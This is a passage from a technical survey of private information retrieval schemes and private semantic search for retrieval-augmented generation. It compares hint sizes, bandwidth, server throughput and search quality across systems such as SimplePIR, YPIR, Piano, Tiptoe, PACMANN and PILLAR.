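For the earlier example of a million 4-kilobyte passages, these formulas give a matrix with about 60,000 rows and columns. The hint would be about 240 megabytes. Each query would take about 240 kilobytes in each direction and 0.4 seconds on one core. The two-server scheme with distributed point functions would need less than 10 kilobytes in total to retrieve the same passage. One column would hold about 16 passages, and the client could read all of them, so the single-server scheme is not symmetric PIR.

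The columns can also hold groups of documents. *PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) puts documents with similar meanings in the same column so that a client can fetch a whole topic at once, which is one way to search by meaning.

### Shrinking the hint

A 240-megabyte hint is a large download for a patient looking up one drug on a phone. Clients must also download parts of it again whenever the corpus changes. Most work since SimplePIR has gone into shrinking or removing the hint.

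DoublePIR, from the same paper, uses the second layer that Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky proposed. To recover one entry, a SimplePIR client needs only one row of the hint and one number from the server's reply. The DoublePIR server combines the hint and the reply into a second, smaller database, and the client privately fetches the part it needs. This second step has its own hint, but it is only 16 megabytes regardless of the number of records.

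That figure is for one-byte records. For longer records, DoublePIR runs a separate copy of the scheme for each entry in a record, and each copy has its own hint. A 4-kilobyte passage takes up about 3,500 entries, so the hints would total more than 50 gigabytes for a 4-gigabyte corpus. DoublePIR is well suited to checking whether an item is on a list, but not to fetching text.

HintlessPIR removes the need to download the hint. The client needs the hint only to compute **Hs**, so it encrypts **s** under a second encryption scheme and sends it with the query. The server computes **Hs** without learning **s** and returns the encrypted result. Tiptoe, a private web search system, uses the same idea with much larger messages.

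The second encryption scheme uses ring LWE, a variant of LWE that replaces lists of numbers with polynomials. One ring LWE ciphertext can hold thousands of values, so the encrypted data takes up about a thousand times less space than it would with plain LWE.

*YPIR* (Menon and Wu, 2024) uses ring LWE to pack DoublePIR's full reply, including the part that would otherwise be the hint, into 12 kilobytes. The server needs a 462-kilobyte key to do the packing, which the client sends with each query. The table gives their measurements for an 8-gigabyte database of one-bit records on one core of an Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C server processor.

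| Scheme | Hint | Upload per query | Download per query | Server time | Throughput per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 362 MB | 362 KB | 362 KB | 0.71 s | 11.3 GB/s |
| DoublePIR | 16 MB | 724 KB | 32 KB | 0.85 s | 9.5 GB/s |
| Tiptoe | none | 33 MB | 8.6 MB | 9.75 s | 0.84 GB/s |
| HintlessPIR | none | 1.4 MB | 1.7 MB | 1.62 s | 4.9 GB/s |
| YPIR | none | 1.5 MB | 12 KB | 0.69 s | 11.6 GB/s |

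YPIR's slight lead over SimplePIR comes from better-optimised code. Menon and Wu's own implementation of SimplePIR was about 10% faster than YPIR on this database.

Whether a hint is worth downloading depends on how often the client queries the database and how often the data changes. On a 32-gigabyte database, a client would have to make 681 queries before SimplePIR used less total bandwidth than YPIR. Menon and Wu also estimated the cost of a service that lets browsers check a public log of website certificates, assuming each browser makes 20 queries a week. With daily updates, DoublePIR would cost $10,863 a week per million browsers, almost all of it for sending hints, compared with $228 for YPIR.

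Updates also require the server to recompute **DA**. For a 32-gigabyte database, this takes SimplePIR more than two hours on one core. Menon and Wu reduced the time to 11 minutes by giving **A** a regular structure that allows faster multiplication.

### Schemes for longer records

YPIR's reply is tiny only when the records are tiny, so passage retrieval needs a different comparison. For long records, Menon and Wu pack a SimplePIR reply instead, which gives the server many more values to pack. Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues compared several schemes on a 1-gigabyte database with records of at least 16 kilobytes, using one core of an Intel Xeon Platinum 8276 to answer queries. None of the schemes requires the client to download a hint, but some require the server to store data for each client.

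| Scheme | Stored on the server per client | Upload per query | Download per query | Throughput per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealPIR | 1.4 MB | 90 KB | 181 KB | 0.11 GB/s |
| Spiral | 12.7 MB | 14 KB | 20 KB | 0.33 GB/s |
| HintlessPIR | none | 488 KB | 1,748 KB | 1.05 GB/s |
| YPIR | none | 686 KB | 120 KB | 1.99 GB/s |
| ZipPIR | 120 KB | 708 KB | 181 KB | 3.02 GB/s |

Spiral uses by far the least bandwidth. A query and its reply come to 34 kilobytes, about twice the size of the record. The client sends a compact query, which the server expands into a full selection vector without decrypting it. This takes a lot of computation, about three seconds per query here, and requires the client to upload more than 12 megabytes of keys in advance.

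Keys that the server stores for a particular client also create a privacy risk. Henzinger and colleagues describe an attack on SealPIR and related schemes in which a malicious server can, in certain settings, recover the client's long-term secret and then decrypt past and future queries. SimplePIR clients draw a new secret for each query, so they have no long-term secret to recover. Stored keys also let the server link all of one client's queries, even if the client connects without logging in.

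ZipPIR compresses SimplePIR's replies with Paillier, the slow encryption scheme from the older designs. The server does the slow Paillier operations while idle, before the query arrives. The client sends only 400 bytes to set this up, but the server has to prepare and store a separate 120 kilobytes for each of that client's expected queries. This may suit a hospital with a known number of staff better than a public website.

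The strongest scheme from 2025, *InsPIRe* (Akhavan Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025), packs the reply with keys a fifth the size of YPIR's. The paper reports up to 50% less communication than YPIR and up to 25% higher throughput, though not necessarily both at once. The software package *inspire 0.2.0* on Docs.rs, which includes a summary of the paper, lists settings for 32-kilobyte records in a 1-gigabyte database that range from 271 to 488 kilobytes per query and from 0.24 to 3.6 gigabytes a second in throughput.

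In 2026, the largest gains in speed came from graphics processors. Sabhnani and Wu (2026), in *From Lattices to Tensor Cores*, redesigned the server's work as multiplications of 8-bit numbers, which the chips that train AI models do very quickly. For a 4-gigabyte database of 32-kilobyte records, their scheme, SandwichPIR, answers a query in 8.2 milliseconds with 688 kilobytes of communication and no hint. Its throughput of 488 gigabytes a second is for a whole graphics processor, so it isn't comparable with the per-core figures above. Sabhnani and Wu report that SandwichPIR is 88 times as fast as the best hint-free scheme on an ordinary processor.

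A corpus can also be too large for one graphics processor's memory. *GPIR* (2026) describes a system that splits the database across several processors and answers queries from many clients together. With four Nvidia H100 processors, it handled 3.76 times as many queries as with one.

For a corpus of a few gigabytes, the server's computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. Each query still requires transferring several hundred kilobytes, but that is about the size of a photograph on a web page.

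### Why the server still reads every record

All these schemes process the entire database for each query. As with two servers, this is unavoidable if the server has prepared nothing in advance, because skipping a record would reveal that the client did not want it.

A SimplePIR server prepares a hint, but this only reduces the cryptographic work, and the server still has to read the whole database. On the machine that Henzinger and colleagues used, one core could read 12.4 gigabytes a second from memory, and SimplePIR reached 81% of that. Other kinds of preparation can avoid the full scan, but they have serious drawbacks. In *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best earlier single-server scheme in which neither side scans the database and the client stores nothing would need 733 terabytes of server storage for about eight million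 records.

One scan can serve several clients, however. If four queries are waiting, the server can read each part of the database once and use it for all four. Menon and Wu found that this raised SimplePIR's effective throughput to 17 gigabytes a second per core, which is more than their machine's memory bandwidth. The clients don't have to coordinate or know about each other.

A single client can also fetch several passages with one scan, which matters for RAG because a model usually reads more than one. Henzinger and colleagues suggest randomly dividing the database into one part for each passage the client wants, and sending one query to each part. The server's total work is the same as for one ordinary query, although the client uploads more. If two wanted passages fall in the same part, the client gets only one of them, so a client that wants five will get between three and four on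 average. It can send extra queries for the rest, but it has to fix the number of queries beforehand, since otherwise the number would reveal something about which passages it wanted.

### What depends on LWE

If someone found a fast way to solve LWE, SimplePIR would still return correct answers, but the server could learn which column the user wanted from every query, including old ones it had kept. Henzinger and colleagues chose their settings so that the best attacks known at the time would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform, but nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible.

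The successors make further assumptions. HintlessPIR, YPIR and InsPIRe all need ring LWE to be hard, as does Menon and Wu's faster method of computing SimplePIR's hint. Ring LWE uses polynomials with a regular structure that an attacker might be able to exploit, whereas the matrix in plain LWE is random. ZipPIR depends on Paillier as well as LWE, because the client sends its LWE secret encrypted under Paillier. Anyone who could factor Paillier's large public number could read that secret and then the query. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor it, while no known quantum method breaks LWE.

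The attack on lattice-based encryption that Privacy International attributed to Anthropic in December 2026 may matter here, because LWE is a lattice problem. Privacy International's description is too general to show whether the attack works on plain LWE, on ring LWE, or on neither at the sizes PIR uses. If it exploits the structure of ring LWE, YPIR and the other compact schemes would be at risk, but the original SimplePIR would not. An attack on plain LWE would threaten all of them.

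If attacks improved modestly, operators could use longer secrets. In SimplePIR, doubling the secret's length would double the size of the hint but leave the size of each query and the server's work per query unchanged. Longer secrets would protect only future queries.

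## Preparing in advance so that a query need not scan everything

In 2000, Beimel, Ishai and Malkin proved in *Reducing the Servers Computation in Private Information Retrieval* that servers storing only the database must scan all of it for every query. To avoid this, they proposed that the servers compute and store extra data before any query arrives.

Their simplest example speeds up the basic two-server scheme, in which each server XORs a random subset of the database's bits. Each server splits the database into short blocks and stores the XOR of every possible subset of each block's bits. To answer a query, it looks up one stored bit per block. With 20-bit blocks and a database of about a million bits (131 kilobytes), it reads about 52,000 stored bits instead of scanning the whole database. But each block has 2²⁰ subsets, so the tables take up almost 7 gigabytes.

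Beimel and colleagues also found faster schemes, but these need even larger tables. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan calculate in *Private Information Retrieval with Sublinear Online Time* (2020) that one of them would need many petabytes for the same million bits. They instead have the client store the prepared data, which can then be much smaller.

### Moving the preparation to the client

The simplest scheme that Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan describe uses two non-colluding servers. Before it has a query, the client randomly divides the *n* positions in the database into √*n* sets of √*n* positions each and sends the sets to the first server. The server returns each set's parity (the XOR of the bits at its positions), and the client stores the sets and parities as its hint.

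To retrieve the bit at a particular position, the client finds the set containing that position, removes the position and sends the rest of the set to the second server. The second server reads these positions, which number fewer than √*n*, and returns the XOR of their bits. The client XORs this result with the stored parity to get the bit.

If the client always removed the wanted position, the second server would know that the client wanted none of the positions it received. The client therefore removes a different position in about one in a thousand queries, for a database of a million bits. Those queries fail, so the client runs several copies of the scheme in parallel.

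With a single server, the client can encrypt its sets homomorphically and have the server compute the parities without seeing them. But in Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan's version, the client has to repeat this preparation for every query.

Piano (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2023) does not use homomorphic encryption. The client downloads the whole database as a stream, computes the parities itself and discards the data as it goes. This full download reveals nothing to the server about the sets. Piano's security assumes only that one-way functions exist, the basic assumption behind symmetric encryption, so an attack on LWE would not affect it.

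### A worked example with sixteen bits

Piano splits the database into √*n* chunks, and each set contains one random position from each chunk. Here are 16 bits in four chunks:

| Chunk | Positions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 1 0 0 1 |
| B | 5 to 8 | 0 1 1 0 |
| C | 9 to 12 | 1 1 0 1 |
| D | 13 to 16 | 0 0 1 0 |

During the download, the client builds the set {2, 7, 9, 16}. The bits at those positions are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the client stores a parity of 0. It also saves a few spare bits from each chunk, including the bit at position 5, which is 0.

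Later, the client needs the bit at position 7. It replaces 7 with the spare position, 5, and sends {2, 5, 9, 16}, because sending only {2, 9, 16} would reveal that the bit it needs is in chunk B. The server XORs the bits at those four positions, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and returns 1. The client XORs this answer with the stored parity, 0, and the spare bit, 0, and gets 1, the bit at position 7.

The server receives one random position from each chunk, whichever position the client wants. This requires the client to choose the spare at random from the whole chunk, so the spare will sometimes be the wanted position.

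### Why the client must replace a used set

Suppose the client used the same set again to fetch position 9, with position 12 as the spare. It would send {2, 7, 12, 16}. The server could guess that both requests came from one set because they share positions 2 and 16. If so, the client must have wanted either 7 and then 9, or 12 and then 5.

Discarding the used set is not enough, because the client would discard only sets that contain records it has wanted, and those records would become rarer in the remaining sets. Over many queries, the server could detect which records appeared less often than chance would predict.

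The new set must therefore also contain position 7. During the download, the client prepares backup sets for each chunk, made up of one position from each of the other chunks. After the query, it takes a backup set for chunk B, say {4, 10, 13}, which has a parity of 0. It adds position 7, whose bit it now knows is 1, and stores {4, 7, 10, 13} with a parity of 1.

In the two-server scheme, the client never runs out of sets because it can ask the first server for the parity of a new random set after each query. A Piano client has only the backups it prepared, so before they run out it has to stream the database again, either all at once or a portion with each query. If similar leaflets were stored together, a patient who often asked about HIV drugs would quickly use up the backups for one chunk. Storing the documents in random order avoids this.

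### Where the square root comes from

If each set has *k* positions, the server reads *k* records for each query. The client needs at least *n*/*k* sets to cover the whole database, so the number of parities it stores times the number of records the server reads per query is at least *n*. Choosing *k* = √*n* balances the two.

Because the sets are random, the client needs extra ones to make sure that every record is included. *SPIDER* (2026), a more recent scheme of this type, uses 2*C* ln *n* × *n*/*k* sets. With *C* = 1, a corpus of a million passages needs about 27,600 sets of 1,000 positions. The chance that a given passage is in none of them is about one in a trillion.

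For 4-kilobyte passages, the parities take up about 110 megabytes. Ten backups and ten spare passages for each chunk would add 80 megabytes. These are enough to fetch 1,000 different passages, with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running out in some chunk. Each query would upload about 1.25 kilobytes and download 4 kilobytes, and the server would read 4 megabytes instead of 4 gigabytes. With SimplePIR, each query would send about 240 kilobytes in each direction.

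Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan proved that this tradeoff is close to the best possible if the servers store the database unmodified. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (Hoover, Persiano and Yeo, 2026) extends the limit to a single server that stores the database in encoded form. The proof covers schemes that use cryptography as a black box, without relying on its internal structure. If the client stores *s* bits and makes a large batch of queries, each query requires, on average, either about *n*/*s* bits of communication or about *n*/*s* bits' worth of cryptographic work by the server.

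Later schemes give designers more choice within this limit. *Plinko* (Hoover, Patel and colleagues, 2024) achieves the best tradeoff for any amount of client storage, so a phone could store less than a workstation and accept slower queries. *Efficient Pre-processing PIR Without Public-Key Cryptography* (2024) reduces communication during a query from about √*n* to about *n*^(1/4). However, the server computes about *n*^(1/4) possible answers, of which the client needs only one (*Enhancing TreePIR for a Single-Server Setting via Resampling*, 2025). With a million 4-kilobyte passages, that means about 32 answers, or 128 kilobytes, so Piano would use less bandwidth.

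### What the client pays

A client that downloads the whole corpus could keep it. A laptop user probably should keep a 4-gigabyte public corpus, because the search would then run locally and the server would receive no queries. Piano makes more sense for a device that can download 4 gigabytes but has room for only a few hundred megabytes.

The preparation reduces total bandwidth only for clients that make many queries. SandwichPIR, the graphics-processor scheme, needs no preparation and uses 688 kilobytes per query on a 4-gigabyte database. A client using Piano would need to fetch nearly 6,000 passages before it used less bandwidth in total than it would with SandwichPIR. At five passages per question, that is about 1,200 questions. Few patients will ask that many, but software that checks prescriptions for a hospital pharmacy might.

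Published per-query averages can obscure how much preparation a scheme needs. *Simple and Practical Amortized Sublinear Private Information Retrieval using Dummy Subsets* (Ren, Mughees and Sun, 2024) reports 47 kilobytes of communication and 4.5 milliseconds of computation per query for a single-server scheme, on a database of 2²⁸ 32-byte records (8.6 gigabytes). These averages include the preparation, spread over many queries. A client that streamed the whole database to prepare would have to make more than 180,000 queries before its average communication could fall to 47 kilobytes per query.

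Clients must transfer and store much more data when the corpus is very large. Hua and colleagues give figures for PACMANN, a search system built on this kind of PIR, with 100 million vectors. Each client downloads 59.6 gigabytes during setup, stores 2.9 gigabytes, and exchanges another 399.4 megabytes after every query to maintain its hint. After 150 queries, these exchanges total about as much data as the initial download.

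Queries are fast for clients that have the resources for the setup. PILLAR, by Nguyen and colleagues, sends the public corpus to each client during setup and can then retrieve documents in as little as 0.098 seconds. *Plinko PIR tutorial* (2025) suggests downloading the data ahead of time, or in the background while a less efficient form of PIR answers any early queries. Every client downloads the same data, so mirrors can help deliver it.

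The stored hint can be a privacy risk. To save space, a client can generate all its sets from one short key. Anyone who obtained both that key and the server's log could regenerate the used sets and see which position the client replaced in each query. A client can avoid this by giving each set its own key and erasing that key after use.

Streaming also gives every client the full corpus, which rules it out for a publisher that sells documents one at a time. Hoover, Persiano and Yeo describe a symmetric version that reveals only the requested records. It needs public-key cryptography during preparation, and each round of preparation supports only a limited number of queries.

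### When documents change

If a corpus owner revises a passage, every stored parity that includes it becomes wrong, and a client that used one would decode incorrect data. To prevent this, the server can send each client the XOR of the old and new versions, and the client can XOR that into every affected parity.

In the example with a million passages, each passage appears in about 28 of the 27,600 main sets, and the client has to find those sets. A simple client checks every set. Plinko generates its sets with a random-looking function that the client can also run in reverse to go directly from a passage to the sets that contain it. The time this takes barely grows with the size of the corpus.

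Every client still has to receive every change, because asking only for the relevant ones would reveal what its sets contain. If 1% of the passages changed each week, each client would have to download about 40 megabytes a week, even if it made no queries. This is reasonable for a library of drug leaflets, but less so for a news archive that changes every minute.

### Having the server prepare alone

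In doubly efficient PIR, the server prepares the database once for everyone, and clients don't have to prepare anything. After that, neither side's work on a query is proportional to the size of the database. Lin, Mook and Wichs built the first such single-server scheme from a standard assumption, ring LWE, in *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation From Ring LWE* (2023). In theory, its query time and communication barely grow with the size of the database.

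*Towards Practical Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval*, by Okada, Player and colleagues, explains how doubly-efficient private information retrieval works. The server finds a polynomial whose value at each record number is the record itself. The client encrypts the number of the record it wants with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the server. The server then evaluates the polynomial at the encrypted number, which gives an encryption of the record.

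Evaluating the polynomial directly would be as slow as a scan, because it has about as many terms as the database has records. The server instead stores tables of the polynomial's values modulo many small primes. For example, suppose the server needs the value of *x*² + 3*x* + 1 at *x* = 8. Tables for the primes 3, 5 and 7 have 15 entries in total. Dividing 8 by these primes leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 1, and the tables give 2, 4 and 5 for those inputs. The only number from 0 to 104 that leaves remainders of 2, 4 and 5 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 is 89, which is the polynomial's value at 8.

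In the real scheme, the server evaluates the polynomial at a ciphertext, so the table entries it reads depend on numbers that look random. The server can therefore skip most of the table without learning which record the client wants.

The difficulty is the size of the tables. For about a million records, Okada and colleagues estimate that a naive version would store at least 10⁷⁸ elements of a few bytes each. They reduced this to about 5 × 10¹¹ elements, but a single query would still need 2.5 trillion lookups. Their software answered queries within minutes on ordinary hardware, but only for databases of about 8,000 records.

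In 2026, Xiao and colleagues cut the server's storage for about eight million records to 171 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of what the best earlier scheme needed. Their scheme answers a batch of 5,461 queries in 112 seconds, an average of 21 milliseconds each. A RAG client that needs five passages would leave nearly all of the batch unused, so the average is of little use for estimating how long it would wait.

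Designers cannot avoid this machinery by switching to simpler cryptography. Hoover, Persiano and Yeo proved that black-box cryptography cannot provide single-server doubly efficient PIR if the server encodes the database without using that cryptography. The scheme by Lin, Mook and Wichs encodes the database this way, but the result does not apply to it because it uses the algebra inside its ciphertexts.

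Schemes with two non-colluding servers need much less storage. Henzinger and Ragavan measured or estimated how much storage several schemes need for databases of up to about a gigabyte. Their comparison does not include the scheme by Xiao and colleagues.

| Scheme | Servers | Storage relative to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Mook and Wichs, with later improvements | 1 | 100 million to 1 billion times |
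| Beimel and colleagues, with later improvements | 2 | 100,000 to 100 million times |
| Henzinger and Ragavan's earlier scheme | 2 | 10 to 500 times |
| Henzinger and Ragavan's new scheme | 2 | about the same size |

In the new scheme, which Henzinger and Ragavan published in November 2026, each server stores only one bit more than the database contains. But to deliver a single bit, each server reads and sends up to about *n*^0.82 bits. For a 4-gigabyte corpus, this formula gives about 50 megabytes. They note that LWE-based encryption could make the messages much smaller, though privacy would then depend on LWE as well as on the servers not colluding.

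Updates don't burden the client in either kind of doubly efficient scheme, but they can require a lot of work from the server. Changing one record changes the polynomial that Lin, Mook and Wichs use, and potentially most of the tables. Henzinger and Ragavan's servers store a Fourier transform of the database, in which each value depends on many records, so a small correction can mean rewriting most of the transform.

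## From fetching a numbered record to searching by meaning

A PIR client has to ask for a record by its number, but the patient asking about St John's wort and dolutegravir doesn't know that the answer is in record 4,012. Some versions of PIR can look up a record by an exact key, such as a drug name, but a question rarely matches one.

An ordinary search engine uses the query to choose each step in finding a record, which a server can't do if it can't read the query. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues explain in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* that the words of a query may determine which machines handle it, which rows of the inverted index those machines read and how they combine the results.

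The client could make them instead and use PIR for each lookup, but the number of lookups would still reveal something about the question. A ten-word question needs more rows of the index than a two-word one, and a search that stops when it finds nothing better will stop sooner for some questions than for others. A private search therefore needs a fixed schedule, which sets the number of rounds and the size of every message before the user asks anything. If the client finishes early, it sends dummy requests for the remaining rounds, which the server can't tell from real ones. If it hasn't finished by the last round, it has to use what it has found so far.

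Most tests of private search use MS MARCO, a collection of real questions asked on Bing, paired with answers that people chose from millions of web pages or passages. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A search scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if the passage is missing from the results. MRR@10 is the average over all questions when only the top ten results count. Recall@10 is the share of questions for which the right passage appears in the top ten.

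### Scoring documents under encryption

In one approach, the server scores documents without decrypting the query. Coeus, a 2021 system, does this for keyword search. The server holds a table with a row for each document and a column for each word, and each entry measures how important that word is to that document. The client sends an encrypted list that marks the words in its query. The server multiplies the table by this list to get an encrypted score for each document.

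Coeus's developers tried it on 5 million Wikipedia articles. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that a query over 360 million web pages would take more than 900,000 core-seconds, or 250 hours on a single processor core, and about 3 gigabytes of traffic. Their own system, Tiptoe, needs far less because it scores short embeddings instead of a column for every word, and returns scores for only a small part of the collection:

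1. Before any queries arrive, the server computes an embedding of 192 numbers for each page and groups similar pages into clusters of about 50,000. It publishes each cluster's centroid, which is the average of its embeddings.
2. The client computes the embedding of the question and finds the nearest centroid.
3. The client makes a list with 192 places for each cluster. It puts its embedding in the places for the chosen cluster, fills the rest with zeros, encrypts the whole list and sends it.
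4. The server multiplies its matrix of embeddings by the encrypted list and returns the result.
5. The client decrypts the scores and uses SimplePIR to fetch the web addresses of the best pages.

This small example has four pages in two clusters, with embeddings of two numbers each:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Row 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

If the question's embedding is (2, 1), cluster 2 has the nearest centroid, so the client encrypts 0, 0, 2, 1. The server computes 1 × 0 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for row 1 and, similarly, 4 for row 2. These are the scores of the two pages in cluster 2. The zeros cancel cluster 1, but the server has processed all four pages and can't tell which cluster the client chose. SimplePIR works the same way, except that its list contains a single 1 where Tiptoe's contains an embedding.

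On 45 rented servers, a search of 360 million pages took 2.7 seconds, 145 core-seconds of computing and about 60 megabytes of traffic. The client and servers can exchange three-quarters of that traffic before the user types the question. The client must also download about 350 megabytes in advance, mostly for the embedding model. When the collection changes, the server can assign new pages to clusters and publish new centroids, which total at most 20 megabytes.

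Tiptoe's results are noticeably worse than an ordinary search engine's. On 3.2 million MS MARCO documents, Henzinger and colleagues report that Tiptoe ranks the best document at position 7.7 on average, compared with 6.7 for a classical keyword formula and 2.3 for a leading non-private system. These averages appear to be inverted MRR scores, since 7.7 is 1/0.13, so they don't show how often the best document was missing altogether. Tiptoe does best on general queries such as "knee pain" and worst on exact strings such as street addresses. The patient's question has elements of both, because it describes a general worry but depends on one rare drug name.

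A Tiptoe client chooses the best results itself after decrypting the scores. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *GoldenRetriever*, have the server choose as well, so that it can send the chosen text to the model host in a single pass. This is difficult because homomorphic encryption provides addition and multiplication but no direct way to ask which of two numbers is larger. The server has to approximate each comparison with a polynomial, which is slow, and finding the top few passages takes a comparison for nearly every pair. GoldenRetriever instead compares each score with a fixed threshold, so 100 passages need 100 comparisons instead of several thousand. It works as follows:

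1. The model host creates a pair of keys and gives the client the public one. The client encrypts the question's embedding and sends it to the corpus owner.
2. The corpus owner's server computes an encrypted similarity score for every passage.
3. The server applies a polynomial to each score. The result is close to 1 if the score is above the threshold and close to 0 if it is below.
4. The server multiplies each passage, stored as a list of token numbers, by its result. This preserves the chosen passages and turns the others into zeros.
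5. The server sends everything to the model host, which decrypts it and writes the answer.

The multiplication needs a result extremely close to 1. If the result were 0.98, token 50,000 would become token 49,000, which stands for something else. The server therefore applies a second polynomial, 35*x*⁴ − 84*x*⁵ + 70*x*⁶ − 20*x*⁷, which is almost flat near 0 and 1 and shrinks an error of 0.02 to about 0.000005. Even a token number of 60,000 is then off by only about 0.3, which rounding corrects.

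With 100 candidate passages, a query took about 17.5 minutes, compared with more than 4.5 hours for encrypted ranking and 3.7 seconds without encryption. With 1,000 passages, it took 73 minutes. The threshold is also hard to set. Each test question had two relevant passages, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lost one of them. A threshold that suits one question may be too strict for another, and the server can't adjust it because it can't see the scores.

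GoldenRetriever is therefore a long way from practical use. It has little purpose for a public corpus, because the server's reply includes an encrypted version of every passage and the model host could more easily download the corpus itself. The model host also holds the key that decrypts the query, so if the same company owns the corpus and hosts the model, it can read the question before any search takes place.

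### Fetching a whole cluster

Tiptoe returns web addresses, but a language model needs text. PIR-RAG, by Wang and colleagues, skips the encrypted scoring and fetches the full text of a cluster. The client finds the nearest centroid, as in Tiptoe, then sends an encrypted selection vector with a 1 for that cluster and receives every document in the cluster. It ranks the documents itself and passes the best few to the model. This takes one PIR query, whereas a design that finds only record numbers or addresses needs more PIR queries to fetch the text.

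This method uses a lot of bandwidth. In a scaling test, the download for one question rose from 47.6 to 474 megabytes as the collection grew. The clusters are columns of one matrix, so they all have to be as long as the largest, and the client downloads that much even if the cluster it needs is small.

Wang and colleagues compared PIR-RAG with their own simplified versions of two other designs on 5,000 MS MARCO documents. NDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 that, like MRR, is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list.

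| Design | NDCG@10 | Time per query | Returns the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a neighbour graph | 0.901 | 12.99 s | no |
| PIR-RAG | 0.799 | 16.84 s | yes |
| Encrypted scoring, in the style of Tiptoe | 0.513 | 23.82 s | no |

The comparison with Tiptoe has limited value. The version tested reveals the chosen cluster to the server, which the real Tiptoe hides. Both designs also search a single cluster, so the choice of cluster is unlikely to explain why one scores so much lower than the other. The test is more useful for comparing PIR-RAG with graph search, but a client could simply download all 5,000 documents.

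Cluster designs lose quality mainly when the right document is in a cluster that the client didn't choose. A centroid is an average of thousands of documents, so it represents any one of them poorly. The patient's question might be closest to the centroid for HIV treatment, while the leaflet that answers it is in a cluster on herbal remedies. An ordinary search engine can search several clusters with little extra work, but a private one needs another PIR query for each additional cluster. Tiptoe reduces the problem by putting the 20% of documents closest to a boundary in two clusters, which adds about a fifth to the server's work.

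### Walking a graph of neighbours

A graph guides the search more precisely. Each document links to several others with similar embeddings, and sometimes to a few less similar ones. The search starts at one document, compares the question with the documents linked from it, moves to the closest, and repeats until no linked document is closer to the question. The patient's search might go from a leaflet on vitamins to one on herbal remedies, then to one on St John's wort, and then to one on its effects on HIV drugs.

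Seeing this path would soon reveal the topic to the server. *PACMANN* (Zhou, Shi and Fanti, 2025) therefore has the client walk the graph. At each step, the client uses PIR to fetch the embeddings and links of the neighbouring documents, then decides where to go next. Documents with different numbers of links would need different numbers of requests, so PACMANN gives every document the same number of links by trimming longer lists and filling shorter ones with random links.

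A search examines a few hundred to a few thousand documents. If every request required a scan of the whole database, this would be far too slow, so PACMANN uses Piano, which avoids the scan. Three further changes cut the total time by nearly 70% in a test on 10 million vectors:

- The client follows three paths at once, which reduces the number of rounds to about a third.
- It starts from the closest of the random embeddings that Piano has already stored on the device, which saves another 20% of the rounds.
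- It sends all the requests for one step as a batch, which cuts the computing time to a quarter, although some requests then fail.

On 3.2 million MS MARCO documents, Zhou and colleagues found the best document for about 63% of questions, compared with 29% when they searched only the nearest cluster. On a larger collection of 100 million image descriptors, a PACMANN search took 3.1 seconds over a simulated network with a 50-millisecond round trip and found nine of the ten nearest neighbours on average.

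PACMANN's setup is demanding because the client has to stream the whole graph and keep gigabytes of data. It also doesn't naturally support updates. A new document would probably need links from existing ones, so adding it would change their records too. Searches also take many round trips. Nguyen and colleagues report 20 per question on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, with an MRR@10 of 0.266. A non-private search of the same embeddings scores about 0.31.

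*Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rounds by adding Tiptoe's encrypted scoring to the graph. The server divides the graph into groups of closely linked documents. One kind of request returns scores for an entire group, and another returns the links for part of a group. The client can go straight to the best documents in a group instead of reaching them link by link. The client also stores the centroids of all the groups, so it can choose a good starting point without contacting the server.

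The comparison of Amora with PACMANN used the 8.8 million passages, embeddings of 768 numbers, and as few rounds as each system needed to reach an MRR@10 of about 0.24.

| | PACMANN | Amora |
|---|---|---|
| MRR@10 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| Round trips per query | 24 | 5 |
| Traffic per query | 405 MB | 7.5 MB |
| Download during setup | 26.4 GB | 476 MB |
| Client storage | 3.6 GB | 476 MB |
| Time per query | 1.56 s | 1.77 s |

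The times include 50 milliseconds for each round trip but not the time to transfer the data. At 400 megabits a second, transferring PACMANN's traffic would take another eight seconds, although some of it only refreshes the client's stored data after the results have arrived. Amora is the better choice for most home connections. But its server has to scan the whole database in every round, so its computing time will grow faster than PACMANN's as the corpus grows.

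### Filtering by keyword, then ranking on the client

Few passages contain the word "dolutegravir", so a keyword search can rule out almost the entire corpus in one step. But the lists in an inverted index have different lengths, so a server could recognise a common word from the size of its reply. The server also can't cut the list down to the best results for a question it can't read. PILLAR, which Nguyen and colleagues published in September 2026, has two versions that solve this. Both use keywords to find candidates, which the client then ranks using embeddings.

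PILLAR-Bin needs only one round to find and rank the candidates:

1. The server builds a table in which every row has room for the same number of passages. A public hash function assigns each word to a row. The row holds the embeddings of the passages with the highest BM25 scores for that word.
2. The client works out which rows its words belong to and fetches them in one batch with PIR. It always requests the same number of rows. If the question is short, it adds random rows, and if the question is too long, it drops some words.
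3. The client ranks all the passages it has received by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.

One more round of PIR then fetches the text of the best passages.

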